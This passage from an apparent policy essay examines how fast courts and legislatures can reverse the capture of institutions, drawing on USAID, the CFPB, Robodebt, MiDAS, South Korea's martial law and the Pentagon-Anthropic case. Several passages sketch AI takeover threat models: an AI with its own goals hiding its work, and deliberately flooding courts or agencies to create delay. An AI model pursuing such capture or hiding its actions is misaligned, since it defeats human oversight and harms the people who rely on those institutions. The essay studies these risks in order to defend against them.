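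It also can't show that AI caused the surge. Plaintiffs without lawyers filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 afterwards, so the increase makes up about 35% of the later cases. AI-like writing grew by 13.9 percentage points, well under half of that. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of cases, but it suggests either that much of the AI use wasn't detectable in the text or that something else also led more people to sue.

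The courts had not been flooded by September 2025 either. Cases filed by lawyers fell slightly, and the total rose by only 2.9%, from 36,697 to 37,765 a quarter. But a larger share of cases now comes from people without lawyers, who don't know the procedure, and judges and clerks have to sort the hopeless claims from the good ones. If their share had kept rising by three percentage points a year, it would be about a quarter of all cases by now.

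### How a backlog could help someone capture an institution

In *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (2025), the law professor Yonathan Arbel argues that most people never pursue most of their legal claims because going to court costs more than the claims are worth. This has let courts promise everyone a hearing while relying on most people not to ask for one. If AI lowers the cost, many more will ask. Arbel worries less about AI giving people bad legal advice than about courts lacking the capacity to hear their cases, so he wants courts to use AI too.

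Even a modest increase in filings can delay cases if a court is already at its limit. Suppose a court receives 100 cases a month and can decide 100. If filings rise by 5%, the backlog grows by five cases a month, and after 20 months a new case waits an extra month. In the benefits agency example, a 30-day court backlog was enough for the vendor to finish before its opponents could stop it. The people who caused the backlog may have had no connection to the vendor.

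Judges can reduce this risk by hearing urgent requests first, so an ordinary backlog should delay an injunction much less than a trial. But they have to recognise which requests are urgent, and an AI can describe every dispute as an emergency. Deliberately flooding a federal court with 10,000 lawsuits would cost about $4 million in filing fees, at about $400 each, unless the plaintiffs were poor enough for a waiver, and judges can punish people who file baseless claims. Public comments are free to submit and carry very little risk for the writer, so agencies are easier to swamp than courts, at least on purpose.

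Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects much worse. In *Ninety-five Theses on AI* (2024) he predicts that the rapid spread of AI agents with roughly human-level reasoning and planning would probably be enough to destabilise most American institutions. He thinks that agencies will need deep reforms to hiring, purchasing and administrative procedure, and that adding layers of oversight to the government's own use of AI makes a breakdown more likely. This is nearly the opposite of Livermore's defence of friction inside agencies.

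Hammond's forecast is much broader than the evidence so far. Agents can already do long software tasks, but the federal courts' burden was growing without reaching a crisis, at least up to September 2025. That counts only slightly against his forecast, because people take time to learn what a new tool can do and the court data stop before the most capable agents came out. The forecast would be more plausible if courts began to miss urgent cases, or if agencies gave up on rules because they could not answer the comments.

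### Why cheap filings are not simply an attack

People who file a complaint with a chatbot's help may have been sacked unfairly or abused by the police, and unable to afford a lawyer. Most are not trying to capture an institution. Cohen-Sasson notes that if more people file and the success rate stays the same, more people win. If 8% of plaintiffs win, for example, an increase from 1,000 cases to 1,500 means 40 more people win. Even those who lose get a hearing, which some of them value. The gains may not go to the poorest, though. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers who had their fees waived fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT came out.

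Easier access to courts can also guard against capture. When an agency's AI wrongly cuts off thousands of people's benefits, an early lawsuit from one of them may be the first public sign that something is wrong. Courts would lose some of these warnings if they kept out bad AI-written complaints by making it harder to sue, and agencies would lose some if they stopped reading their public inboxes because of the hoaxes.

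*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (2026), an essay by Justin Curl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, gives reason to think that AI-written filings will achieve less than people fear or hope. It applies the idea of AI as normal technology to the law and finds three obstacles. Rules on who may practise law limit what AI services can offer. When one side in a lawsuit uses AI to produce more arguments and documents, the other does the same, and both may end up doing more work for the same result. And a human judge still has to decide the case at human speed.

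Cohen-Sasson's results fit this argument well. AI seems to have helped people get into court, but judges kept applying the same tests and dismissed most of the flagged complaints that had concluded. A captor who needed a favourable judgment would face the same judges, and filing many well-written briefs would not oblige them to agree.

But when a vendor installs its system under authority an official already has, the caseworkers and claimants are the ones who need a ruling, and they wait in the same queue as everyone else.

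## Can slow courts undo what was done quickly?

By the time the caseworkers and claimants in that queue win, the vendor's system may have been running for a year and the caseworkers may have other jobs. A judge who agrees with them must still find a remedy that would help. Whether capture is reversible depends on how much a court can restore at that point.

No court has yet had to undo the capture of an institution by fast AI. The closest evidence comes from officials who acted faster than judges could respond, and from simple automated systems that made wrong decisions in bulk. These cases are a fairly good guide to what courts could do about AI, because mostly the same law governs who can sue and what a judge can order, whether a person or a program did the damage, and a scattered workforce is just as hard to rebuild. They tell us less about how an AI would act. The officials worked largely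 in the open, and the automated systems followed fixed rules and stopped when someone switched them off, whereas an AI with goals of its own might hide its work and could finish sooner. Closing an agency also differs from capturing it, since a captor usually wants the agency to keep working.

### How USAID closed

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) ran most American foreign aid. Congress wrote the agency into law in 1998. The 2024 spending law required officials to consult congressional committees before they reorganised or shrank USAID. It also required 15 days' notice before they spent money on many such changes, so the law already imposed a short delay.

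Judge Theodore Chuang's opinion in *J. Does 1-26 v. Musk* (2025) describes the first five weeks almost day by day.

| Date, 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 20 January | President Trump orders a 90-day pause in new foreign aid spending |
| 27 January | A team from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) arrives at USAID, and 58 senior officials go on leave |
| 1–2 February | The website goes down and 2,000 email accounts stop working |
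| 3 February | The headquarters closes, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio writes to Congress about a "potential reorganization" |
| 7 February | A judge orders USAID to bring back staff on leave |
| 13 February | Another judge bars the government from freezing existing grants and contracts |
| 21 February | The first judge ends his order |
| 23 February | USAID puts nearly all its staff on leave and starts dismissing about 2,000 |
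| 10 March | Rubio announces that he has cancelled 83% of USAID's programmes |
| 18 March | Chuang rules that the shutdown was probably unconstitutional |
| 28 March | An appeals court suspends Chuang's order |
| 1 July | The State Department takes over what is left of the programmes |

The first judge, Carl Nichols, acted hours before USAID was due to put another 2,104 people on leave, at 11:59 p.m. on 7 February. That would have brought the total to 4,244 of its 4,765 direct employees. Nichols blocked the plan and brought back the 2,140 already on leave. But two weeks later he refused to issue a longer injunction. He found that the employees had not shown they were likely to suffer irreparable harm, and that they probably had to take their complaints to the boards Congress set up for federal employment disputes. USAID sent out the new leave notices two days later.

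Judge Amir Ali's order of 13 February barred a blanket funding freeze but let officials enforce the terms of particular contracts, so they went through the contracts one by one and cancelled most of them. In early March the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to leave in place an order to pay about $2 billion for work that aid groups had already done. Ali then required payment for work done up to 13 February but did not revive the cancelled contracts.

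Chuang had little left to restore on 18 March. Customs and Border Protection had moved into USAID's headquarters, and someone had dismantled its classified computer systems. He also found that USAID's own officials had probably approved most of the dismissals and cancellations, so he did not reverse them. He told Musk and DOGE to give staff back their access to computer systems and to take no further steps towards closing the agency, according to *J. Does 1-26 v. Musk* (2025), a ruling by the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Maryland. He also wanted a written agreement that USAID could return to its building if the plaintiffs won. The Fourth Circuit suspended the order ten days later.

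Aid groups sued to make the government spend money that Congress had set aside for foreign aid, and in September Judge Ali ordered it to do so. On 26 September the Supreme Court suspended his order for $4 billion, four days before the legal authority to spend that money ran out. The justices described their view as preliminary, but that authority expired before any court could reach a final decision.

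Judge Roger Gregory of the Fourth Circuit pointed out that in 2023 House members introduced a bill to abolish USAID, but Congress increased the agency's funding instead. In July 2025, with the agency already gone, Congress agreed to cancel about $8 billion of foreign aid. Party control had changed in between, so the later vote does not show that the closure changed anyone's mind. Still, opponents of closing USAID had to win only one vote in 2023, while by mid-2025 they would have had to pass a new law to rebuild it, and the president could have vetoed that law.

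### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) after the 2008 financial crash to police products such as mortgages and credit cards. In February 2025 it seemed likely to be dismantled, like USAID. On 3 February an acting director told staff to pause most of their work, and four days later Musk posted "CFPB RIP". On 10 February a new acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to do no work without permission. The D.C. Circuit's *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (2025) reports that the bureau dismissed 215 probationary and fixed-term employees, including the official who helps student borrowers, and planned to lay off at least 80% of the rest.

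A staff union had sued on 9 February, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's docket for *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (2026), and consumer groups and others later joined the lawsuit. On 14 February the government agreed to a court order that stopped further dismissals while Judge Amy Berman Jackson considered the case. After a two-day hearing, she concluded that officials were trying to shut the bureau down completely and issued a preliminary injunction on 28 March. The injunction required officials to take back the people they had dismissed, restore cancelled contracts and keep the complaints line open.

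The injunction nearly failed within three weeks. On 11 April the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court above Jackson, let the bureau dismiss employees it had individually assessed as unnecessary for its legal duties. Days later the bureau sent layoff notices to more than 80% of its staff. Jackson quickly paused the layoffs, and on 28 April the appeals court withdrew its permission. In August an appeals panel ruled 2 to 1 that Jackson should not have issued the injunction. But the full court agreed to rehear the case, and the injunction stayed in force.

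By 2026 the two sides were arguing over a smaller cut. The bureau had shrunk from about 1,723 employees to 1,174 and wanted to keep 556, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit sends CFPB restructuring dispute back to district court* (2026). In an April filing, the CFPB (2026) complained that the injunction largely froze its staffing at the level the previous administration had chosen. On 19 June the full D.C. Circuit sent the new plan to Judge Jackson but refused to let the cuts start in the meantime or to give her a 45-day deadline (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans*, 2026).

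The dispute over layoffs is now on hold. In July both sides asked Jackson to wait until the Senate had decided whether to confirm Brian Johnson as director, so that he could decide whether he wanted the cuts. She agreed and kept the injunction in force, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB and NTEU jointly seek and obtain stay of litigation* (2026). If the Senate has not confirmed a director by 3 January 2027, both sides must tell her the next day whether they want to keep waiting. A Senate committee approved Johnson by 13 votes to 11 on 17 September, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). That month a judge also ruled that the administration's 2025 attempt to cut off the bureau's funding was unlawful, as two other judges already had, according to Berry's *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (2026).

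So the bureau survived, but with about a third fewer people. The injunction limits layoffs but does not stop anyone from resigning. In May 2026 the bureau said it would move all staff to Washington, and Vought told them that refusing would mean leaving the agency, according to Banking Dive. Jackson has kept the bureau open long enough that a Senate-confirmed director may decide its size, but she has not restored the workforce it had in January 2025.

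### Did the CFPB survive because its judge was quicker?

The first court orders came about equally fast.

| | USAID | CFPB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officials first pause the agency's work | 24 January 2025 | 3 February 2025 |
| First court order protecting staff | 14 days later | 11 days later |
| Staff on leave or dismissed by then | 2,140 of 4,765 | 215 of roughly 1,700 |
| How long the protection lasted | two weeks | still in force in July 2026, after changes on appeal |

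Officials had got further at USAID by the time a judge stepped in. They had put 45% of staff on leave there, while the CFPB had dismissed about one in eight. But Nichols's order brought the USAID staff back, so it was still possible on 7 February to save the agency's workforce. The bigger difference is that his order ended after two weeks, while the CFPB's staff stayed protected until Jackson had heard the evidence. In the timing model, a temporary order counts as a response only if it lasts until something more permanent replaces it.

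The two cases also differed in ways unrelated to timing. Groups that used the CFPB's services joined the union's lawsuit, so the case did not rest only on lost jobs. Congress had given the bureau specific duties, such as running a complaints line, and a judge could check whether it was performing them. Its money comes through the Federal Reserve, so much less of it expires if officials wait out the financial year. USAID worked in foreign affairs, where judges usually give presidents more freedom. Chance also mattered, because the bureau would have lost its injunction if the full D.C. Circuit had let the panel's decision stand.

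Two cases are too few to show how much each of these mattered, but they show that a quick first order isn't enough and that an agency can survive if a judge keeps it running during the lawsuit.

### Why a win can come too late

Plaintiffs can lose time by suing in the wrong court. Congress sends most disputes over federal jobs to special boards, which can order an agency to take people back and pay their lost wages. The D.C. Circuit panel thought this was a good enough substitute for a lawsuit. The CFPB's union replied that a board might not put people back into jobs that no longer exist. For about half of 2025, the main board also had too few members to decide appeals. The Supreme Court has likewise sent challenges over cancelled research grants to a court that mostly awards money. Each of these routes splits the closing of an agency into many separate disputes about jobs and contracts.

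Plaintiffs can also sue the wrong people. The USAID employees sued Musk and DOGE, arguing that Musk was using the powers of an office to which the Senate had never confirmed him. They did not sue USAID, Rubio or the president. All three Fourth Circuit judges agreed that this omission was enough to suspend Chuang's order. Gregory thought the shutdown was probably unconstitutional, but he wrote that he had to agree with the result because of the missing defendants. It was also hard to tell who was in charge. The government's lawyer could not tell Chuang who had formally run DOGE before 25 February.

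Even plaintiffs in the right court with the right defendant may find that a stay lets the action continue while they wait. A formula that Judge Richard Posner proposed in a 1986 business case helps explain why judges disagree about who should wait. He thought a judge should grant an early injunction if

*P × harm to the plaintiff without it > (1 − P) × harm to the defendant with it*

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win the case, and harm means the part that a final judgment can't repair. Suppose dismissed employees have a 70% chance of winning. Losing their jobs does them 10 units of harm, and an injunction would do the government 5. The left side is 7 and the right side is 1.5, so the judge should grant the injunction. But if the judge thinks that back pay would later repair nine tenths of the employees' harm, the left side falls to 0.7. The government can then go ahead,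 although it will probably lose.

Judges don't have to use this formula, but the Fourth Circuit's reasoning was similar. It held that money could repair most of the harm the USAID employees described, but that no payment could make up for a court blocking the president's instructions. The harm to the agency hardly counted because USAID was not a plaintiff and the employees could ask the court to consider only their own losses.

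Yaradi (2026) argues in *The Regrettable Rebirth of "Irreparable Harm to the Government"* that in 2025 the Supreme Court almost always assumed that the government suffers irreparable harm when a judge blocks its policy. Before granting a stay, courts are supposed to consider whether the side asking for it is likely to win, whether that side would suffer irreparable harm without it, how much the stay would harm others, and the public interest. When the justices explained themselves, they sometimes mentioned the harm to the government and left out the harm to the other side. A close case then goes to the government. The Court ruled against the Trump administration in only five of its 25 emergency decisions that year.

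The administration chose which cases to take to the Supreme Court, presumably ones it expected to win, so we can't infer much about the hundreds of other lawsuits from its 80% success rate. The Court's assumption also has some merit, because a president has only four years and can't get back time lost to a judge's mistake. In the foreign aid case, the Court did weigh the harm to both sides, and said that the harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs appeared to outweigh the harm to the aid groups. But if judges assume irreparable harm to the government in every case, an official who acts first can usually keep going until the case ends.

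Compensation also goes only to people who can sue for it. An employee may get back pay and a contractor may recover costs, but a patient abroad who missed treatment because a clinic closed has no realistic claim in an American court.

### Two systems that made mistakes in bulk

Robodebt, the Australian welfare scheme that Niu discusses, began as a pilot in 2015. It compared people's welfare records with tax office records of their yearly income. Australia works out welfare payments every two weeks, but Robodebt often divided the yearly income evenly over the 26 fortnights and counted the result as the person's income in each one. For example, someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost their job would have a yearly income of A$26,000. Robodebt would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when they were out of work and properly claiming benefits,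 and so demand some of the benefits back.

At its height, Robodebt started about 20,000 checks a week, roughly as many as the older system had made in a year. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging did not prove that a person owed anything. The government did not appeal, so no court reviewed his reasoning, and his decision bound officials only in that case. They kept using averages for more than two and a half years. In November 2019, in a test case that the government had stopped defending, the Federal Court declared one woman's debt unlawful.

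This seriously weakens the idea that appeals protect people from fast systems. Someone appealed early on and won, but the tribunal corrected one debt at a time while the software created thousands more every week.

Michigan's system, MiDAS, started in October 2013. It checked unemployment claims for fraud and often issued findings of guilt automatically. The penalty was four times the amount in question, plus interest, and the state could take it from people's wages and tax refunds. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state took their money, because MiDAS had sent its questions to online accounts they no longer used. The unemployment agency stopped the automatic findings in August 2015, a few months after claimants sued in federal court, and then spent about two years rechecking old cases.

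| | Robodebt | MiDAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions | about 470,000 debts | 40,195 fraud findings made by the system alone |
| What was wrong | no legal basis for debts that relied only on averaging | 85% of those findings were wrong |
| Time from start to stop | more than 4 years | nearly 2 years |
| Refunds | about A$750 million, from 2020 | about $21 million by 2017 |
| Further compensation | A$112 million approved in 2021; A$475 million agreed in 2025 | $20 million approved in 2024 |

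Staff had played some part in another 22,589 of Michigan's fraud findings, and 44% of those were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the comparison does not show exactly how much the staff helped. But if 44% of findings are still wrong after a person reviews them, claimants can't rely on that review to protect them.

In both Michigan and Australia, refunds came years before compensation for the harm. Michigan argued that people could not sue the state for money over violations of its constitution, and claimants did not defeat that argument in the state's supreme court until 2022. The settlement that followed paid about 3,000 people, far fewer than MiDAS had wrongly accused. In Australia, the two amounts of compensation average about A$1,350 for each of the roughly 433,000 people affected, some of whom had waited ten years.

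### What courts could put back

Reversal returns people or an institution to roughly where they were, while compensation pays for damage that remains. The four cases include examples of both, and of harm that was neither reversed nor compensated.

| | Reversed | Compensated at most | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| USAID | withheld payments for finished work | lost wages and cancelled contracts | the agency, the expired $4 billion and treatment that patients missed |
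| CFPB | the 215 dismissals and many cancelled contracts | lost wages | work that nobody did in February 2025, and the loss of staff who resigned |
| Robodebt | unlawful debts and the money people had repaid | distress and years without the money | deaths |
| MiDAS | false fraud findings and the money the state had taken | bankruptcies and damaged credit, for those in the settlement | the same harm to people outside it |

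Some of the losses in the last column are personal. A royal commission on Robodebt heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after receiving debt notices. One plaintiff in the CFPB case said his wife could not meet the student loan official because the bureau had dismissed that official. His wife died before the court put anyone back to work.

The courts did best with harm that existed mainly as an entry in a record, such as a debt, a fraud finding or a person's employment status. An agency that still exists can correct such an entry years later. Australia and Michigan could recalculate what they owed because their welfare offices were still open. USAID had lost its staff, building and computer systems within weeks, so a court could no longer save it by cancelling the order that closed it.

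A captured agency may be easier to recover than a closed one, because its offices and legal powers still exist. A judge could cancel the contract of the vendor that runs a benefits agency's claims system. But if nobody else can decide claims, benefits would stop the next day, and the judge might let the vendor continue while the agency looks for a replacement. Compensation would not help much, because the vendor could pay every dismissed caseworker a year's wages and still control the claims.

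AI could speed up part of the repair. Michigan took about two years to recheck its fraud findings, and a good AI system might do most of that work in days. But it could not bring back caseworkers who had moved on, and an agency without them would have few people to check the AI's corrections.

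## How fast institutions can act in an emergency

Institutions can sometimes act quickly, although the courts took years to deal with Robodebt and could not save USAID. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's parliament voted to cancel martial law about two and a half hours after the president declared it.

President Yoon Suk Yeol's conservative party held a minority of seats in the National Assembly, which had rejected his budget and was trying to remove several officials. On live television he accused the opposition of working with North Korea and declared martial law. The decree banned political activity, including sittings of the Assembly, and put the media under military control. The German research institute GIGA (2025) calls this an attempted self-coup, in which an elected leader illegally takes power from the legislature or courts.

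| Korean time | What happened | Time since the declaration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law | 0 |
| 10:28 p.m. | The defence minister orders the arrest of politicians on a list | 1 minute |
| 12:36 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter the Assembly building | 2 h 9 min |
| 12:48 a.m. | The Assembly opens an emergency session | 2 h 21 min |
| 12:50 a.m. | Yoon orders commanders to break into the chamber and drag members out | 2 h 23 min |
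| 1:02 a.m. | Members vote 190 to 0 to lift martial law | 2 h 35 min |
| 1:11 a.m. | Soldiers start to withdraw | 2 h 44 min |
| 4:30 a.m. | Yoon's cabinet ends martial law | 6 h 3 min |

In the timing model's terms, noticing took no time, because Yoon announced on television what he was doing. Deciding took 2 hours and 35 minutes. Formal enforcement took another three and a half hours, but the soldiers began to leave nine minutes after the vote, without waiting for Yoon to give in.

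The Assembly finished voting only 26 minutes after soldiers entered the building, but the Speaker, Woo Won-shik, had delayed the vote just long enough to make sure it followed the rules, according to *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea* (Delury, 2025). Yoon had been less careful. His cabinet meeting lasted about five minutes, and he did not put the declaration in writing as the constitution requires. The Constitutional Court later held these breaches of procedure against him.

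The response was quick, but the earlier warning had not worked. Yoon's circle had been planning since about March 2024, and opposition politicians said publicly in September that he might declare martial law. Delury writes that few people believed it because the idea seemed so preposterous.

### Four months to remove the president

The Assembly needed 200 of its 300 members to impeach Yoon. The first attempt, on 7 December, failed because most of his party stayed away. After large protests and new revelations about the plot, the party let its members attend, and on 14 December the Assembly impeached him by 204 votes to 85. Twelve members of his own party voted to impeach him.

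Impeachment suspended Yoon's powers at once, but only the Constitutional Court could remove him permanently. The court had 180 days to decide and took 111. Two earlier cases had taken it 63 and 91 days (Snyder, *Yoon Suk Yeol’s Declaration of Martial Law, Investigation, and Impeachment*). It held 11 hearings and heard 16 witnesses (Yeo and Foreman, 2026, *From martial law to democratic renewal in South Korea*). On 4 April 2025 all eight justices voted to remove Yoon, although five of them presumably leaned moderate to conservative. Voters chose a new president 60 days later, and in February 2026 a criminal court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection.

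The court could take its time because Yoon could not use his presidential powers while he waited. At USAID, by contrast, officials kept closing the agency while judges considered whether they were allowed to. Delury thinks the court's slow pace may have made its ruling more credible, since nobody could accuse the justices of rushing.

The wait also gave people time to interfere. Three of the court's nine seats were empty when the case began, and removing a president takes six votes, so a single justice could have blocked Yoon's removal. The acting president refused to fill the seats, and the Assembly impeached him too. His replacement appointed two justices. In January a mob of Yoon's supporters stormed a different court and searched for the judge who had approved his detention.

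### What made the quick vote possible

South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law, but he must lift it if a majority of all Assembly members demands this. That required 151 votes, and the president could not veto the result or suspend the Assembly. The 190 members who voted to lift martial law included 18 from Yoon's party, but the motion would have passed without them. Nobody had to ask a court for an injunction or argue about who would suffer irreparable harm, because the constitution already required the president to comply with the vote.

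The rule was useful only because members reached the chamber. Some of them, including the 67-year-old Speaker, climbed over the Assembly's perimeter fence to get past the police. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey there and asked the public to come and help. People blocked armoured vehicles with their bodies, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*. GIGA credits civilians with keeping the soldiers out of the main hall.

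The soldiers were also slow. The Australian Institute of International Affairs finds that commanders in the field deliberately delayed the operation, and that several military lawyers had told them martial law was illegal. Some troops on their way to an election commission building stopped at rest stops, and others went to a convenience store for noodles. The deputy head of the intelligence service testified that he refused to help with the arrests. But many units obeyed, and GIGA thinks a less amateurish attempt might have worked.

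If an AI captured an institution without force, the constitutional rule would remain in place and legislators could enter the chamber freely, but they would have no decree to vote down. The rule covers martial law, and an agency can gradually hand its decisions to a vendor's system without declaring it. The Assembly could pass an ordinary law against the arrangement, but the president could veto it. With all 300 members voting, an override would take 200 votes, ten more than the Assembly got that night.

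Citizens could still protest, sue and vote, but only if they knew something was wrong. Koreans knew within minutes because they saw it on television. Australians learned about OpenAI's break-in at the Medicare website after 97 days, and gathering outside a building would not have helped at any point.

The Korean soldiers' hesitation would be the hardest part to replace. In a capture without force, agency staff could stall in the same way, but not if AI had taken over their work. Rozenshtein mentions the idea of building AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, but points out that we still need to work out how to teach a model what following the law means, whereas the soldiers could suspect that their orders were wrong without a precise definition.

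The Assembly's speed is a counterexample to Posner and Vermeule's claim that legislatures act too late in a crisis. But it is encouraging mainly for cases that resemble a coup, where the threat is obvious and a single vote can end it. It is weaker evidence about how a legislature would handle an unannounced takeover.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

American courts can also act within weeks. In late 2025 the Department of Defense asked Anthropic to let it use the company's AI model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those two as well.

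The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how quickly the government acted against Anthropic. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump posted a message telling every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk and that military contractors could no longer do business with it. Several agencies cut off Claude within hours. The department wrote its four-page justification on 2 March, the next business day, and formally designated the company on 3 March.

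Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the department had relied on two different statutes. The courts disagreed at both stages.

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic sues | 9 March | 9 March |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocks the government's measures | 8 April: lets the exclusion continue during the case |
| Main ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government, 2 to 1 |
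| Afterwards | ruling still in effect on 25 September | 13 October: Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

Judge Rita Lin in California issued her injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued. She delayed its effect for a week, and it came into force on 2 April, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

That makes the response time 34 days. Anthropic took ten days to sue, the judge took 17 and the delay added seven. This is much faster than the 90 days opponents needed in the invented benefits agency example. But Anthropic learned of the decision from public posts and could afford excellent lawyers. A claimant whose benefits stopped because of a change in a vendor's software would probably need longer just to find out what had happened.

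The injunction did not reverse one loss that Anthropic had already suffered, when a business partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) also did not force the military to keep buying Claude, and it left the department free to move to other AI providers by lawful means.

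The D.C. Circuit weighed the harm differently in its 8 April order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but described it as mainly financial and "relatively contained". They thought it would be worse to force the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier in the middle of a war. They agreed to hear the case quickly, but the main ruling still came more than six months after Anthropic sued.

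In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority decided that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute gave the Pentagon enough reason to think the model might be unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor who openly enforces restrictions is not the kind of risk the law describes.

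The broader measures that Lin struck down remain blocked, including the order to all federal agencies and the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. Anthropic's exclusion from Defense Department work, which rests on the other statute, remains in force. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

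### A quick way to remove a vendor

The dispute is partly about whether a vendor could capture the military. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. A vendor would have that power if an army could not fight without its software. If the accusation were true, the government would need to be able to remove the company quickly, before it became impossible to replace.

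Lin found no evidence for it. She wrote that Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, and could not change the model or shut it down once it was in place. By her August ruling, the government had largely stopped disputing this and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully explain. Lin concluded that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public, and had violated its rights by giving it no chance to respond first.

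Two of the appeal judges worried more about the technology. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". On that reasoning, the government could justify excluding almost any AI company it had stopped trusting. That would strongly protect against capture by a vendor, but it would also give the government a powerful way to punish any vendor that disagreed with it.

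It is hard to let officials act quickly against a dangerous vendor without also letting them punish an outspoken one. A hearing before the decision would help people tell the two apart, but it would also warn the vendor. If an emergency procedure skips the hearing, judges have to decide afterwards which kind of vendor it was, and in this case they still disagreed seven months later.

The case also gives some rare evidence of how long an institution needs to stop using an AI system once it decides to. Several civilian agencies blocked Claude on the first day, and the Treasury removed it within about a week. The Defense Department gave itself 180 days. Many agencies therefore did not yet rely deeply on Claude, though we don't know how much their work suffered without it. They could also switch to competing models, unlike the benefits agency that depends on a single vendor.

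### Emergencies that might not end

The obvious way to make institutions respond faster is to give one person the power to act at once. American presidents already have many such powers, some from the Constitution and others from Congress. Abraham Lincoln claimed constitutional authority when he blockaded Southern ports in the Civil War, and Franklin Roosevelt used a statute to close every bank in March 1933.

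Rozenshtein fears that AI could make these powers permanent. He argues that the real limit on them has been that emergencies were rare and temporary. AI could let foreign attackers find weaknesses in power grids, banks and water systems faster than anyone can fix them, which would keep the country under constant threat.

He imagines an AI-driven attack on such systems. Within hours, the president invokes emergency powers, and AI starts monitoring all network traffic and screening financial transactions. The crisis ends in two days, but the monitoring continues, and the president can use it in the next emergency. Congress reacts too late, secrecy hides the details, and judges defer to the president. The president's own AI may even decide whether there is an emergency.

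Rozenshtein counts more than 40 national emergencies still in effect, and Congress's 2001 authorisation of force against those behind the September 11 attacks also remains law. These powers have lasted without AI, which supports his concern that emergency powers outlast their causes but weakens his claim that AI would break a system that used to work. AI might make old powers matter more, because a president could use them without hiring thousands of people.

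On deference, the record is mixed. The Supreme Court upheld Lincoln's blockade, and in 1944 it upheld an order that forced Japanese Americans from their homes. Rozenshtein acknowledges exceptions. In 1952 the Court stopped President Truman from running the country's steel mills less than two months after he seized them. It also ruled against the government over the detention of terrorism suspects, but in 2004 and 2008, years after the attacks that led to the policy. The Anthropic litigation points both ways as well. Lin refused to accept national security as a sufficient reason, while the D.C. Circuit wrote that it does not lightly override the department's judgment on such matters. (Rozenshtein has taken a side in that case, having filed a brief supporting Anthropic.)

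South Korea supports his main worry, because the emergency power was itself the threat. President Yoon could declare martial law alone under the constitution. He did so on a false pretext, and no court could have stopped him that night. The Assembly saved itself with another fast power, which needed 151 members to agree and could only end the emergency. If members had ended martial law by mistake, during a real invasion for example, Yoon could have declared it again. But if he had succeeded in arresting them, there might have been no Assembly left to end it.

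The Korean case is easier than Rozenshtein's in one important way, because legislators could see that there was no emergency. That helps explain why nobody who voted took Yoon's side. After a real attack on the power grid, many legislators might want the president to have more power, and they would depend on the government to tell them whether the danger had passed. Even if they could vote quickly, a majority might still vote to keep the emergency powers in place.

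Congress would also find it harder to end an emergency by vote, because the president can veto its resolution, as President Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to end his national emergency at the Mexican border. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. An American president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of just over a third of one chamber, while a president under the Korean rule would need half the legislature.

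Rozenshtein suggests Congress could make emergencies expire after 30 or 60 days unless someone renews them. A time limit would help against the monitoring in his scenario, which is harmful because it stays in place for years. It would have come too late in Seoul, where the president ordered soldiers to drag legislators out of their chamber less than two and a half hours after he declared the emergency.

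## Proposals to make power slow to grant and quick to stop

The vote that ended martial law in Seoul could take a power away from the president but could not give one to anybody. Some reformers want more procedures like this, so that people have to wait to gain new power over an institution but not to stop someone abusing it. On this third view, who has to wait matters more than the total delay. The timing model supports this view, because a delay in approving the vendor's plan helped the benefits agency's defenders and a delay in court hurt them.

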